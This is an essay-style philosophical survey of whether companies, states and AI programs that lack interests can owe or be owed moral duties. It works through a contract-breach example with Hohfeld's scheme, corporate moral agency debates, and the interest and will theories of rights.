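# Duties between agents that have no interests of their own, and whether those duties can depend on agreement

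## What does it mean to owe a duty, and which agents have no interests?

Companies, states and some computer programs pursue goals, make agreements and break them. But on many views in moral philosophy, nothing is good or bad for a company in the way that things are good or bad for its owners and employees. Philosophers and legal theorists therefore disagree about whether one such agent can owe anything to another, and whether what it owes can depend on what the two have agreed.

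Suppose that Alder, a company, agrees to deliver 1,000 machine parts to Birch, another company, for $50,000. The parts cost Alder $40,000 to make and are worth $70,000 to Birch, so the deal would add $10,000 to Alder's accounts and $20,000 to Birch's. Then Alder does not deliver. Birch has paid nothing yet, but its accounts end up $20,000 lower than if Alder had delivered. Its shareholders get a smaller dividend, some of its workers stand idle for a week, and a customer waits for a machine. Each of these people loses something. Has Alder wronged Birch as well as these people, only these people, or nobody?

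In law the answer is fairly easy. Birch is the party that can sue, because the law counts companies as persons. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, classes both limited companies and states as "artificial persons", a category separate from human beings. But this settles little about morality. Many of the writers Kurki discusses hold that a legal system can make virtually anything a legal person. If they are right, Birch's standing in court is no evidence that anyone could wrong it morally.

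### Having a duty and owing it to someone

A person can have a duty without owing it to anyone. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, takes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: cutting down a redwood just for fun. Most people would call this wrong, and it makes sense to say that everyone has a duty not to do it. But the duty rests on the value of the trees, and the vandal need not have wronged anyone. By contrast, someone who promises to help Stephanie move house and then stays in bed has done wrong and has also wronged Stephanie. Philosophers call this kind of duty a directed duty, meaning that it is owed to someone in particular and that breaching it wrongs them. Directed duties need not come from promises. Jonker points out that burning down Stephanie's house would wrong her even if she were a stranger.

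The person wronged by a breach of duty may not be the person it hurts most. Roth (2020), in *Directed Duty, Practical Intimacy, and Legal Wronging*, imagines a promise made to a man to look in on his elderly parents. The parents are not counting on the visit because it is meant to be a surprise. If the visit never happens, the person wronged is the son, even though he is at worst mildly annoyed and his parents, left without company, lose the most.

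Birch is in the son's position, because Alder made its agreement with Birch. Birch's idle workers are in the parents' position, because they lose something but Alder promised them nothing. But the son is a person who can be annoyed, and it is far from obvious that Birch has anything equivalent. Jonker remarks in a footnote that J and S in "J owes it to S" must both refer to persons, "or perhaps groups of persons". On that view, Alder can owe Birch a duty only if the tentative extension to groups is correct and covers Birch.

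We can usually recognise a directed duty by what its recipient can do. The recipient can demand performance, so someone acting for Birch can ring Alder and insist on the parts. In the usual vocabulary, Birch has a claim against Alder, which is more than an opinion about who should have what. A trade journalist can claim that Alder owes Birch the parts, but only Birch can claim the parts (Jonker takes this contrast from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose example was a debt of five dollars). The recipient can also release the other side, which means cancelling the duty. If Birch tells Alder to forget the order, Alder is free of the duty, even if Birch's workers would much rather have had the parts. After a breach, the recipient can complain on its own behalf, and any apology or compensation should go to the recipient, so Alder should apologise to Birch rather than to the local chamber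 of commerce.

These marks are useful, but none of them is a perfect test. Third parties also make demands and blame people, and Jonker sees no mistake in this, as when the public is indignant at a celebrity who has been violent towards a partner. The person owed a duty also cannot always release others from it. Parents owe care to small children, as Roth notes, and a small child cannot release them. Jonker adds the duty not to enslave someone, which holds whatever that person says. Roth replies that this duty is probably not owed to anyone in particular. That seems hard to accept because, as Jonker argues, it would be strange if breaking a minor promise to someone wronged her but enslaving her did not.

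Writers also disagree about which mark is most fundamental. For Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, my duty to you simply is your standing to demand the action. Jonker emphasises who should receive the apology and redress after a breach, and who has the power to forgive. Hayward (2013), in *On Prepositional Duties*, doubts that "a duty to someone" has any neutral meaning beyond the thought that something about the duty matters in a way that involves the other party. Hayward thinks we need moral argument to determine what that something is, because the phrase itself doesn't tell us. Writers also dispute whether a duty gets its direction from the recipient's control over it or from the recipient's interests. These disagreements matter little for the sale of the parts. In an ordinary commercial contract, the same party can demand performance, release the other party from the duty, complain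 of a breach and claim compensation, so it is clear enough what someone means by saying that Alder owes the parts to Birch.

### Hohfeld's scheme

The standard vocabulary for such relations comes from Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an American law professor. Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers let one word do several jobs. "Contract" was a bad offender. It can mean the agreement, which is a matter of what the parties thought, wrote and did, or it can mean the obligation that the law attaches to those facts. In the case of the parts, the letters and signatures are one thing and Alder's obligation to deliver is another. Anyone who believes that an agreement creates a duty has to explain the step between them. (Hohfeld's own list of the facts that create a contract includes the fact that each party is a human being. Taken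 strictly, that would shut out Alder and Birch, though in practice companies contract all the time.)

His best-known contribution is a table of paired positions, beginning with claim and duty. Hohfeld (1919), in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, gives the example of a landowner, X, who has a right that Y stay off the land. X's right and Y's duty towards X to stay off are equivalent, the same relation described from each side. Hohfeld suggests "claim" as the best word for a right in this strict sense. Once the sale is agreed, Birch has a claim that Alder deliver the parts, and Alder has a duty to Birch to deliver them. Alder, in turn, has a claim to $50,000, which Birch has a duty to pay.

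Power and liability form another pair. A power is the ability to change a legal relation by choice, and a liability is the position of a party whose legal relations another can change. In Hohfeld's example, A mails B an offer to sell some land for $10,000. B can now bind them both by mailing an acceptance. If the land is worth $15,000, this power is worth about $5,000 to B.

Suppose the sale of the parts began in the same way, with a written offer from Alder. Alder does not yet owe Birch any parts. Birch has the power to create that duty by accepting, and Alder has the corresponding liability until it withdraws the offer or a reasonable time passes. By Hohfeld's arithmetic, the power is worth about $20,000 to Birch. When Birch accepts, claims and duties replace the power.

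Birch then has a different power, which is to release Alder. *Legal Rights*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the parallel case of a creditor, who can forgive a debt that no other private party can cancel. Alder's liability here is to being released, so a liability in Hohfeld's sense need not be a disadvantage.

An agent can have a power without having permission to use it. Suppose Alder has also promised Birch not to sell this batch to a third company, Cedar. Alder may still be able to make Cedar the owner of the parts by selling them, but it owes Birch a duty not to do so. Hohfeld makes the same point about a landowner who has contracted with one man not to sell to another.

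Moral philosophers have adopted Hohfeld's legal scheme. They use the term "normative power" for the ability to create, change or cancel a duty by an act intended to do so. Promising is the usual moral example, and releasing someone from a promise is another. Alder and Birch clearly have legal powers of this sort, but it is much less clear whether they have moral ones.

### Goals and interests

An agent here is anything that pursues goals using information about the world. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how things are to be, and can act on its surroundings so that the two match. An agent can meet these conditions without feeling anything. Being an agent is also different from having interests. Something is in an entity's interests if it makes that entity's existence go better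 for it, and against its interests if it makes that existence go worse for it. An entity whose treatment matters morally for its own sake is called a moral patient.

A thermostat is about the simplest case there is. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a discussion of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, shows how to describe one in terms of belief and desire. We could say that the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. But the wiring fully explains the same behaviour. An animal looking for food is different, because it searches in many ways and responds to many cues, and it is hard to state what these have in common without mentioning food. So a thermostat has a goal only in a thin sense, if at all, and even if it does have one, nobody supposes that a cold room is bad for it.

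A chess program is a better candidate for agency. It keeps track of the position and selects moves that tend towards checkmate, and treating it as trying to win helps an opponent predict its next move. When it loses, its goal is unmet, but most people would say that nothing bad has happened to it. This illustrates the difference between having goals and having interests.

Birch, the company, is a more complicated agent than any chess program. List argues that talk of a company's aims is more than shorthand for its managers' aims, because economists need it to explain what firms do. List also suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Birch's goal is profit, and Alder's breach cost it $20,000, but it does not follow that the breach was bad for Birch in any way that matters for Birch's own sake.

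A dog has interests but cannot make agreements, whereas Birch signs contracts every week and may have no interests of its own. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, holds that many of the higher animals have appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, and that satisfying these together makes up the animal's own good. A trustee who looks after money left to a dog therefore does more than the caretakers of the Taj Mahal. They may have strict duties regarding the building, but they keep it in repair for the sake of people who value it, since it has no good of its own. Feinberg adds that a dog cannot make a promise or enter into a contract.

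The line between goals and interests is less firm than these examples suggest. Feinberg thought that interests are somehow built out of wishes, urges and the like, and he included "unconscious drives, aims, and goals". If an unconscious aim is enough, a company or a chess program might be able to have interests. Anyone who thinks they have none needs to say what else an interest requires, and the most common suggestion is consciousness.

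### Which agents might have no interests?

An agent without interests has goals but no welfare that matters for its own sake. Companies are the most familiar candidates. A company's good or bad year can apparently be fully restated as good or bad news for its owners, staff, lenders and customers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as obvious that some corporations can be made better or worse off, and in that sense have interests, although these interests "do not seem of inherent moral value". Companies therefore remain candidates on this view, but a critic may reasonably ask why a corporation's interests should count for nothing in themselves.

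States are candidates for much the same reason. List counts them among group agents and recalls that scholars often modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as rational players in a game. A state has no feelings beyond those of its people. But politicians and historians speak of national interests that outlast every living citizen, and someone who takes this talk literally will say that conquest is bad for the state itself as well as for its inhabitants.

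The dispute over whether AI programs have interests is mostly about consciousness. List, writing with driverless cars, drones and trading systems in mind, thought that a conscious AI system might have a case for a stronger moral status, but called that prospect very hypothetical. Others may think it more likely. Anyone who thinks that having goals is enough to have interests will not require a program to be conscious. Whether a company or a program can have moral duties is a separate question from whether it has interests.

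So some of these agents may turn out to have interests. The question about Alder and Birch is what they can owe each other if they have none.

### Three accounts

On the legal-only account, agents without interests owe each other legal duties but no moral ones. Alder owes Birch the parts only because of contract law, and would owe Birch nothing if no law applied.

On the agreement-based account, agents with no interests owe one another what they have agreed to. Alder offered the parts and Birch accepted, so Alder wrongs Birch by withholding them, even if nothing is ever good or bad for Birch.

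On the effects-based account, these duties rest on the interests of the people affected. Alder ought to deliver because shareholders, workers and customers stand to lose if it does not, and if the breach wrongs anyone, it wrongs them.

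## Can an agent without interests have duties at all?

Alder can owe Birch something only if Alder is the sort of thing that can have duties. Whether Birch can be owed a duty is a separate question. Most philosophers who write about companies think that companies can have duties. LeBar (2019) describes the view that General Motors itself belongs to the moral community, along with the people in it, as controversial but widely accepted. Donaldson (2019), in *Androids and Corporations*, says that only a small minority deny that companies have any moral agency. A moral agent here is an agent that can recognise moral considerations, act on them and answer for what it does, so a dog looking for food is an agent but not a moral agent.

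### The case for companies

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that companies act on intentions of their own. His argument rests on what he called a corporate internal decision structure. *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (Strudler, 2023) describes this structure as an organisation chart that gives people roles, together with a statement of the company's basic policies. French holds that a company acts intentionally when an employee carries out its policy and follows its procedures. Suppose Alder's rules let its sales director sign contracts worth up to $100,000, and its policy is to sell to any buyer with good credit. When the director signs a $50,000 contract with Birch, Alder has agreed to sell. If the director uses company notepaper to order a private swimming pool, only the director has acted.

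A critic could reply that company policy is only a written record of what the directors want. Christian List and Philip Pettit, who wrote a book on group agency, answer that a group can reach a judgment that none of its members holds. Suppose Alder's three-member board must decide whether Alder owes Birch compensation. The members accept that compensation is due if and only if the agreement was valid, Alder broke its terms and Birch lost money.

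| | Agreement valid? | Terms broken? | Birch lost money? | Compensation due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. Two of the three members accept each condition, but all three reject the conclusion they jointly imply. The board can avoid the contradiction by voting on the conditions and accepting the conclusion that follows. Alder then judges that it owes Birch compensation, although Ana, Ben and Chloe all think it doesn't.

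List connects such cases to formal results about voting. The members' views together may determine what the group thinks. But if the group is to stay rational, its view on a question can't in general depend only on the members' views on that question. So "Alder thinks it owes compensation" need not be shorthand for what the directors think. However, the example doesn't show that Alder understands the judgment, and the directors chose the voting procedure.

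A large firm's commitments can also differ from those of its staff in more ordinary ways, without an unusual pattern of votes. *Corporate Crocodile Tears* (Björnsson and Hess, 2017) describes an invented chemicals firm, Acme, whose directors vote to make steel additives because Acme is committed to profit and to industrial chemicals, whatever they personally think of the product. Junior staff also decide which proposals reach the board, so directors who all care about the environment may approve a dirty process because nobody showed them the cleaner one.

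Having judgments does not by itself give an agent duties, and Pettit connects the two through what he calls conversability. A conversable agent, unlike a hurricane, can be challenged with reasons and can give reasons in return. Pettit's *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* argues that companies are conversable agents and that conversable agents can properly bear responsibility for what they do, so companies can too. For example, Birch can write to Alder that the parts are late and that nothing in the contract excuses the delay. Alder can defend itself, or admit the fault and change its production schedule.

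List argues that it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, so long as its decisions do respond to them. This is a reply to the objection that Alder is conversable only indirectly, through the people who answer its letters. The reply seems right but incomplete. People also respond to reasons by means of their parts, but Alder's staff understand the letters they answer, whereas a person's neurons don't.

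Blaming companies is appealing partly because blaming individuals sometimes seems inadequate. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List, following Pettit, thinks that holding the company responsible might have closed this gap. But he warns that wanting to close a gap proves nothing about who is responsible, since a hurricane isn't responsible just because it did great damage and nobody is much to blame.

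List therefore sets three conditions for being a responsible agent. The agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to make them or reasonable access to it, and control its choice between the options. None of these conditions mentions feelings or welfare, so a company whose ethics committee can stop a project might meet all of them and still have no interests.

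### Does a moral agent have to be a person?

Hess (2013), in *If You Tickle Us*, explains why many people resist this conclusion. They reason that if companies are moral agents, they are persons, and that persons are entitled to significant rights and protections that have traditionally belonged to human beings. They find it absurd for companies to have such rights, so they conclude that companies are not moral agents. The worry is also practical, since the US Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* gave companies broad rights to spend money on political speech.

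Hess rejects the first step, arguing that being a person, in the sense that brings those protections, requires a kind of vulnerability that companies lack. The title echoes Shylock's speech in *The Merchant of Venice*, in which he points out that Jews, like Christians, bleed when pricked and die when poisoned. Alder can lose its factory and go bankrupt, but it can't bleed. If Hess is right, an agent can have duties without the kind of welfare that those protections are meant to safeguard.

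Donaldson had argued similarly in earlier work that companies are moral agents but not moral persons. The legal scholar Amy Sepinwall replied that this is impossible, because any moral agent is thereby a moral person. She shares Donaldson's aim of holding companies to account without giving them all the rights of human beings, but thinks this aim needs a different justification.

If a "moral person" is anything that has moral duties, Sepinwall's claim is true by definition and doesn't show whether Alder has a welfare. If "moral person" means a moral patient, the claim needs a further argument, because being able to reason about right and wrong doesn't obviously give an agent a good of its own. Human beings have both, but a company differs from a human being in exactly the respects that might matter. A defender of Sepinwall could say it is unfair to make demands of an agent and then give it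 no moral weight. That objection is serious if the agent can suffer, but it is hard to see how the agent could be treated unfairly if nothing is good or bad for it.

Donaldson's more recent approach starts from the observation that people build companies to do things. He calls a company a "sophisticated functional artifact", closer to a decision-making AI system than to a snow shovel, and argues that its rights and responsibilities depend on its purpose. A robot that directs traffic might have something like a right not to be hit by cars, but no right to vote. Donaldson thinks that a firm making ball bearings may have fairly narrow obligations, while a hospital must also pursue health. Alder, with its machine parts, would resemble the ball-bearing firm. This approach helps explain why companies might have some duties and rights and not others. It doesn't explain why they have any, since a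 snow shovel also has a purpose but has no duties.

### Can a company be guilty without feeling guilty?

Another objection is that only something capable of guilt can have moral duties. When we blame people, we want them to see that they did wrong and to feel guilty about it, but a company apparently can't feel anything. Its apologies would be insincere and made on the advice of its lawyers.

Björnsson and Hess reply by distinguishing what guilt does from how it feels. Guilt moves people to make amends because they did wrong, whether or not apologizing would benefit them. It also keeps their attention on what matters morally when other concerns might distract them. If a company has some other mechanism that does both, they argue, it has what moral agency requires. They call this a "moral equivalent" of guilt and leave open whether it is guilt in the full sense.

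In their example, a competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to accept that Acme is responsible. Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins the expensive work of assessing and then cleaning up the damage. Staff become more careful about pollution, partly without noticing, and the new habits last. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false.

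The difficult part is showing that Acme isn't just protecting its reputation. Björnsson and Hess say that Acme may have a standing commitment to compensate its victims, which can trigger payments without anyone first calculating whether they are worthwhile. Acme may have adopted this commitment for the sake of its image, but people's sense of guilt may also have evolved because it was useful, and we don't call their remorse insincere for that reason. The comparison is fair, but the real test would be a case in which paying is expensive and nobody outside would ever find out. Probably some companies would pass and many would fail. Björnsson and Hess accept that not every company has the necessary mechanisms.

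For an agent without interests, the most serious version of the objection is that guilt has to hurt. If it does, only agents for whom things can go badly can have duties, which rules out agents without interests. Björnsson and Hess deny that pain is necessary. They also say that a guilty company goes through disruptive internal conflict, which it is motivated to avoid, and that this can satisfy the demand for retribution as well as pain can. Their first claim is more convincing than their second. Disruption may frustrate the company's goals, but that will not satisfy a person who wants wrongdoers to suffer.

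Their argument is also conditional. They claim that if a company can have beliefs and intentions because something in it plays the right role, it can have guilt on the same terms. A reader who finds corporate guilt ridiculous can accept the conditional and conclude that companies don't have beliefs either.

### Who is the company?

Strudler accepts for the sake of argument that groups can have beliefs and intentions, and asks which group the company is. At Volkswagen, engineers directed by management fitted diesel cars with devices that detected emissions tests and made the cars look cleaner than they were. If "Volkswagen" means the managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. If it means the whole workforce, anyone who blames Volkswagen has to explain how the people who fitted windscreens and served lunch became part of an agent that committed fraud.

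Strudler compares the company to a ship that three pirates have seized. They enslave the crew and agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The pirates have turned the ship, but it would be odd to say that everyone on board has.

Pettit answers that other members of a company commit themselves to stand behind what its spokespeople say. Strudler thinks few employees do anything like this. A Volkswagen electrician agrees to do wiring, not to clean the toilets, let alone to defraud regulators. French's organisation chart doesn't provide the missing connection either. Strudler imagines drawing up a chart that includes himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that lets him commit crimes. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, Boris Johnson has not taken part. Requiring the people on the chart to be employees doesn't help. Suppose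 Volkswagen dismisses Gustav, who trims its trees, and then hires his new firm to trim the same trees. It seems arbitrary to say that his work was Volkswagen's act before the change but not after it.

These examples show that most employees bear no responsibility for the fraud, but not quite that Volkswagen bears none, because a company can be guilty without its employees sharing the guilt. Björnsson and Hess point out that we don't transfer blame from a person to the cognitive systems that made the decision, and they see no reason to do so from a company to its management. They also think a company and its management can both be responsible, as when one person hires another to do something wrong. Strudler's charge of redundancy is strongest where a few managers planned the wrong, as at Volkswagen. It is weaker for the ferry company, where carelessness was spread through the whole organisation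 and no small group had decided on it.

Strudler's view also leaves more room for duties without interests than it seems to, because he allows that a group of managers can be a responsible agent. Ana, Ben and Chloe's board might therefore have duties even if Alder doesn't, and a board seems no more likely than a company to have a welfare of its own.

### From companies to AI systems

If a company can be a moral agent, the same reasoning may apply to machines. List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He sees no reason in principle why the hardware should matter, so an AI system that met his conditions of moral judgment, knowledge and control could be responsible too. In 2021, he thought existing systems did not meet them.

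List discusses two ways of building a system that could make moral decisions. Programmers could write moral constraints into it, which makes its behaviour easier to check in advance, but moral rules are very hard to write down completely. They could instead train it on many examples of good decisions, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. This may come closer to human judgment, but the system's behaviour is harder to verify.

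A company can't act unless some of its members do, whereas a program may run for a long time with little or no human input. List takes this as a reason not to assume that people are responsible for everything a program does. Parents shape their children, but they don't normally answer for what those children do as adults. On the other hand, a company can draw on the moral understanding of its staff, while a program, which has no staff, would have to respond to reasons in some other way. Language models can now give a justification for almost anything they do when asked, so the outward part of Pettit's test is no longer much of an obstacle. It is harder to tell whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that guided it, though the same doubt arises about the reasons a company gives in public.

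Donaldson takes a different view of machines. He says that if a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, we hold its designers responsible, and a judge might send a designer to prison but would not sentence the car. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison between companies and AI. If a company can be responsible because it is a complicated artefact that makes decisions, a sufficiently complicated car can't be exempt just because it is an artefact. Excluding both would be more consistent, and List notes that the philosophers Hakli and Mäkelä do so.

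### If the sceptics are right

If neither companies nor programs can have moral duties, the duties fall on people. List describes the roles that would make someone responsible for what a group or an AI system does: knowingly and willingly carrying out the act, authorising it, or designing the organisation or system that produced it. At Alder, the people in these roles might include the manager who held back the parts, the directors who approved the decision and the founders who set up the company's procedures. For an AI system, they would include its operators, owners and designers.

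Strudler would stop prosecuting companies but would still have victims of their managers' wrongs compensated from company funds, on the grounds that shareholders accept this risk when they invest. Where nobody can build an AI system that is itself responsible, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for the harm even if they did nothing wrong. Arrangements like these can give a company legal duties without treating it as a moral agent.

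The sceptic has to accept that some harms have no wrongdoer. If everyone at Alder took reasonable care and the parts still never arrived, nobody has failed in a moral duty, even if a single person running the whole business would have. And if Alder can't have moral duties, it can't have one to Birch, whatever the two signed, though Alder's managers may still owe something to Birch's shareholders, workers and customers.

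## Can a duty be owed to an agent that has no interests?

Even if the sceptics are wrong and Alder can have moral duties, it might owe nothing to Birch. People have duties concerning redwoods and old paintings without owing anything to them, and Alder's duty to deliver could concern Birch in the same way. To find out whether it does, we need to know what makes a duty owed to one party and not to another. Philosophers mostly discuss this as a question about rights, but their theories also apply to duties, since Hohfeld pairs every duty owed to a party with a claim held by that party.

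### The interest theory

The simplest theory is that we owe a duty to whoever benefits from it. *A Benefit Theory of Rights* (2024), a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives a version by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham held that if a duty makes someone other than its bearer better off, that person has a right to its performance. This gives rights to too many people, because Birch's workers would be better off if the parts arrived, so Alder would owe the parts to them as well.

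Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, sets two conditions for having a right. The holder must be the kind of thing that can have rights, and something about the holder's well-being must be reason enough, unless other considerations outweigh it, to hold someone else to a duty. So Birch's workers don't have a right to the parts just because they would gain from them. Their gain would have to justify Alder's duty.

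Raz then considers who can have rights. If he promises the owners of some plants to water them, the watering benefits the plants, but they have no right to it because their flourishing has no "ultimate" value, meaning value that doesn't derive from what it contributes to something else. By the same test, anyone who thinks a dog's well-being matters only because it enriches the owner's life must conclude that dogs have no rights, but that conclusion doesn't follow if a dog's well-being matters in itself.

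By this test, Birch seems to be in the same position as a plant. Raz says that the interests of companies are "merely of instrumental value", so the $20,000 that Birch loses matters only because of what the money would have done for people. But his full condition is that an individual can have rights either if its well-being is of ultimate value or if it is an "artificial person", such as a corporation. He later writes that banks have "legal and moral rights".

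Raz defends this addition briefly, saying that whatever explains how artificial persons exist, act and have duties also explains how they can have rights. This is plausible for legal rights. People set up companies to trade through them, and Birch would be little use for trading if others could sue it but it couldn't sue them. But the usefulness of a legal device doesn't show that anyone can wrong it. The step from having duties to having rights also needs an argument. Raz mentions the view that anyone with duties can have rights, as part of what he calls the reciprocity thesis, but he declines to examine that thesis.

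The addition also changes the character of the theory. One attraction of the interest theory is that babies can have rights without being able to do anything. But Birch differs from a plant because it can act. So while Raz grants rights to human beings because of their welfare, he seems to grant them to companies because of their agency, and he doesn't say why agency should be enough. If an "artificial person" is simply a legal person, the result is even stranger, because a parliament could give a garden moral rights by registering it.

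The example of a journalist's right to protect sources gives Raz's exception some support. This right rests on the journalist's interest in collecting information, and that interest deserves protection only because it serves the public, but the right still belongs to the journalist. Perhaps Birch holds its claim in the same way, and the claim matters because of other people's interests. However, the journalist is a human being whose well-being has ultimate value, and Birch isn't. The example shows that people who can already have rights may get some of them for instrumental reasons, but not that something with only instrumental value can have rights at all.

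An interest theorist who wants a single principle should therefore drop the exception and accept that Alder can't owe Birch anything. A theorist who keeps the exception concedes that something besides welfare can make a party able to have rights.

Wright (2021), in *Why Moral Rights of Free Speech for Business Corporations Cannot Be Justified*, uses John Stuart Mill's account of moral rights to set a stricter requirement. Mill thought that these rights protect our vital interest in security, and that violating them provokes an almost animal desire to retaliate. A company feels no outrage when someone dissolves it, so Wright concludes that it lacks the interest needed to justify a right to free speech. The argument is less convincing for a claim to 1,000 machine parts. A human buyer's vital security rarely depends on machine parts either, but most people would still say that a seller who kept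 them had wronged the buyer.

### Interests that come with a position

Another version of the interest theory looks more promising for Birch, because it doesn't depend on what the recipient actually cares about. In *Contractualist Justification and the Direction of a Duty*, Jonker discusses a mother who promises her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter resents being expected to sew and doesn't want the machine, but she keeps quiet to spare her mother's feelings. The mother still owes it to her. Jonker explains this by saying that the daughter has a "generic interest" in the promise. Someone has a generic interest in a thing if it is reasonable, and reasonably foreseeable, that a representative person in their position would take an interest in it. For example, the owner of a diary has a generic interest in its privacy, even if it records only the weather.

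Several people may have generic interests at stake, so Jonker uses contractualism to decide which of them the duty is owed to. Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We compare the interests that favour rival principles, one pair at a time, and the duty is owed to the person whose generic interest prevails.

Buyers usually have good reason to care whether their goods arrive, and sellers know it. Birch therefore seems to have a generic interest in delivery simply because it is the buyer. But Jonker doesn't draw this conclusion. In a footnote, Jonker asks whether someone can owe it to T-Mobile to pay a phone bill, and leaves the question for later.

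Jonker's account of why generic interests matter may not extend to Birch. On that account, when we protect these interests we respect the capacity to choose what to value, which Jonker calls characteristically human. Coral helps to build a reef but doesn't choose to value it. Jonker also imagines an AI system that correctly judges opera to be valuable but can't develop the dispositions to act and react that valuing opera involves. If Birch resembles that system, Alder shows it no disrespect by keeping the parts. Birch meets some of the requirements for taking an interest, since it keeps track of its orders and acts to protect them, but Jonker's description also includes emotional reactions. Björnsson and Hess might offer a functional substitute for these, as they did for guilt, but it would be just as controversial.

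Legal duties are easier to explain. Jonker describes a wealthy man who inherits the copyright in his stepmother's famous novel. He did none of the work and may not care who copies it, yet others have a legal duty to him not to copy it. He has what Jonker calls a legal interest, because the law determines that it is reasonable and foreseeable for a copyright holder to care about copying. Jonker intends the account to cover games and etiquette too, since their rules can also create duties that don't match anyone's real interests. In a chess match between two programs, for example, the rules could treat each program as having an interest in the other moving only on its turn.

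Contract law can do the same for Birch, which explains how Alder legally owes it the parts. This would help explain a moral duty only if the law's decision also changed what is morally reasonable to care about. Jonker finds this conceivable but doesn't argue for it. Even then, Birch would need to be capable of caring.

### The will theory

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that accounts like Hohfeld's made rights redundant, because if a right is only the other side of a duty, a full list of duties leaves nothing for rights to add. Hart's answer, as Pomona College's notes explain, was that rights add choice, because a right-holder controls someone else's duty. As Schaab (2017) states the theory in *Why it is Disrespectful to Violate Rights*, one party has a right to another's action if and only if the first can legitimately waive or enforce the other's duty.

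Birch seems to qualify easily, since it can release Alder or sue. Neither act requires anything to be good or bad for Birch.

The theory needs a careful definition of control. In an example of Margaret Gilbert's that Jonker discusses, Jane promises Diana to look after little Timmy all night unless Timmy says she needn't. Timmy can let Jane off, but Jane owes the duty to Diana. Jonker suggests that a will theorist can explain this, because only Diana can cancel the whole arrangement or pass her power on to someone else. Similarly, Alder's contract might allow an independent engineer to excuse a late delivery. Alder wouldn't owe the parts to the engineer, since only Birch could cancel the order altogether.

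The theory has trouble with small children and with the duty not to enslave, because both involve rights that the holder can't waive. These are good objections to the theory as a complete account of rights, but they show only that some right-holders lack control. They don't count against Birch, because Birch has control.

Jonker presses a more relevant objection, that the will theory explains things in the wrong order. We can't tell whether someone has the power to demand or waive an action unless we already know that the action is owed to them. Otherwise a demand is just an order. In law, we know that Birch can release Alder because contract law makes Birch the party to whom Alder owes the parts. But to know whether Birch can release Alder from a moral duty, we would first have to know whether Alder owes Birch that duty. To solve this, Jonker uses an interest theory to explain when someone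 is owed a duty, and the will theory to explain what follows from being owed it. A will theorist could instead look for a source of Birch's moral power that doesn't presuppose the duty. Until someone finds one, Birch's legal power of release is weak evidence of a moral one.

Wright argues that companies don't have the necessary power of choice. She accepts that a company with a settled way of making decisions can choose in a thin sense. But on the Kantian view that she takes to justify the will theory, rights rest on an innate freedom to set and pursue ends, and we pursue ends with our bodies. A company has no body. It might use its members' bodies, but they can always refuse to carry out its decisions. If Birch's board decides to release Alder, for example, the clerk can refuse to send the letter.

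It isn't obvious why this possibility should matter. A paralysed person may also depend on an assistant to send letters, but the decision to send one is still theirs. Wright could answer that the paralysed person at least makes the decision without anyone's help, whereas Birch needs its directors even for that. But that would be an objection to the idea that companies make decisions, which Wright has already granted. Emphasising bodies would also favour a program that controls a robot over a large company, which seems an odd way to decide who can release a debtor.

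Wright's argument is about free speech, which nobody can transfer. Rights of property and contract can be transferred. The philosopher Adina Preda argues that will theorists must let right-holders transfer the powers that go with their rights, and that the recipient then becomes the right-holder. Wright agrees that this is generally correct, though not for innate rights. So Birch's founders could give Birch money and the power to bargain with that money. This is a better basis for Birch's claim than any freedom of its own. However, the founders never had a claim to these particular parts, so they must have transferred a general power to acquire claims. Someone could also still say that the founders were only acting together under the name "Birch".

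### What buyers want

The philosopher Leif Wenar ties claims to roles. Schaab sets out his definition, which concerns systems of norms, such as a legal system, and the kinds of party that they mention. Applied to sales, it gives a buyer a claim when the norms support three statements:

1. Sellers, as sellers, have a duty to deliver to buyers, as buyers.
2. Buyers, as buyers, want sellers to fulfil this duty.
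3. Other things being equal, it is appropriate to enforce the duty.

"Want" here means that the role alone gives anyone in it a reason to want the thing, whatever their state of mind. Journalists, as journalists, want to keep their sources secret, even if one of them longs to reveal a name. So Birch, as a buyer, can want the parts without wanting anything the way a hungry person wants food.

The first condition excludes bystanders. Prisoners have a legal duty to stay in prison, and wardens no doubt want them to, but the law doesn't describe this as a duty to wardens, so wardens have no right to it. For the same reason, Birch's workers have no claim to the parts. This also seems to answer Jonker's worry that Wenar's theory might give a claim to a promisee's mother, who generally wants the promise kept too. Jonker's more difficult objection is that if we say buyers as such want delivery, we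 may simply be stipulating it or assuming the norm we set out to explain.

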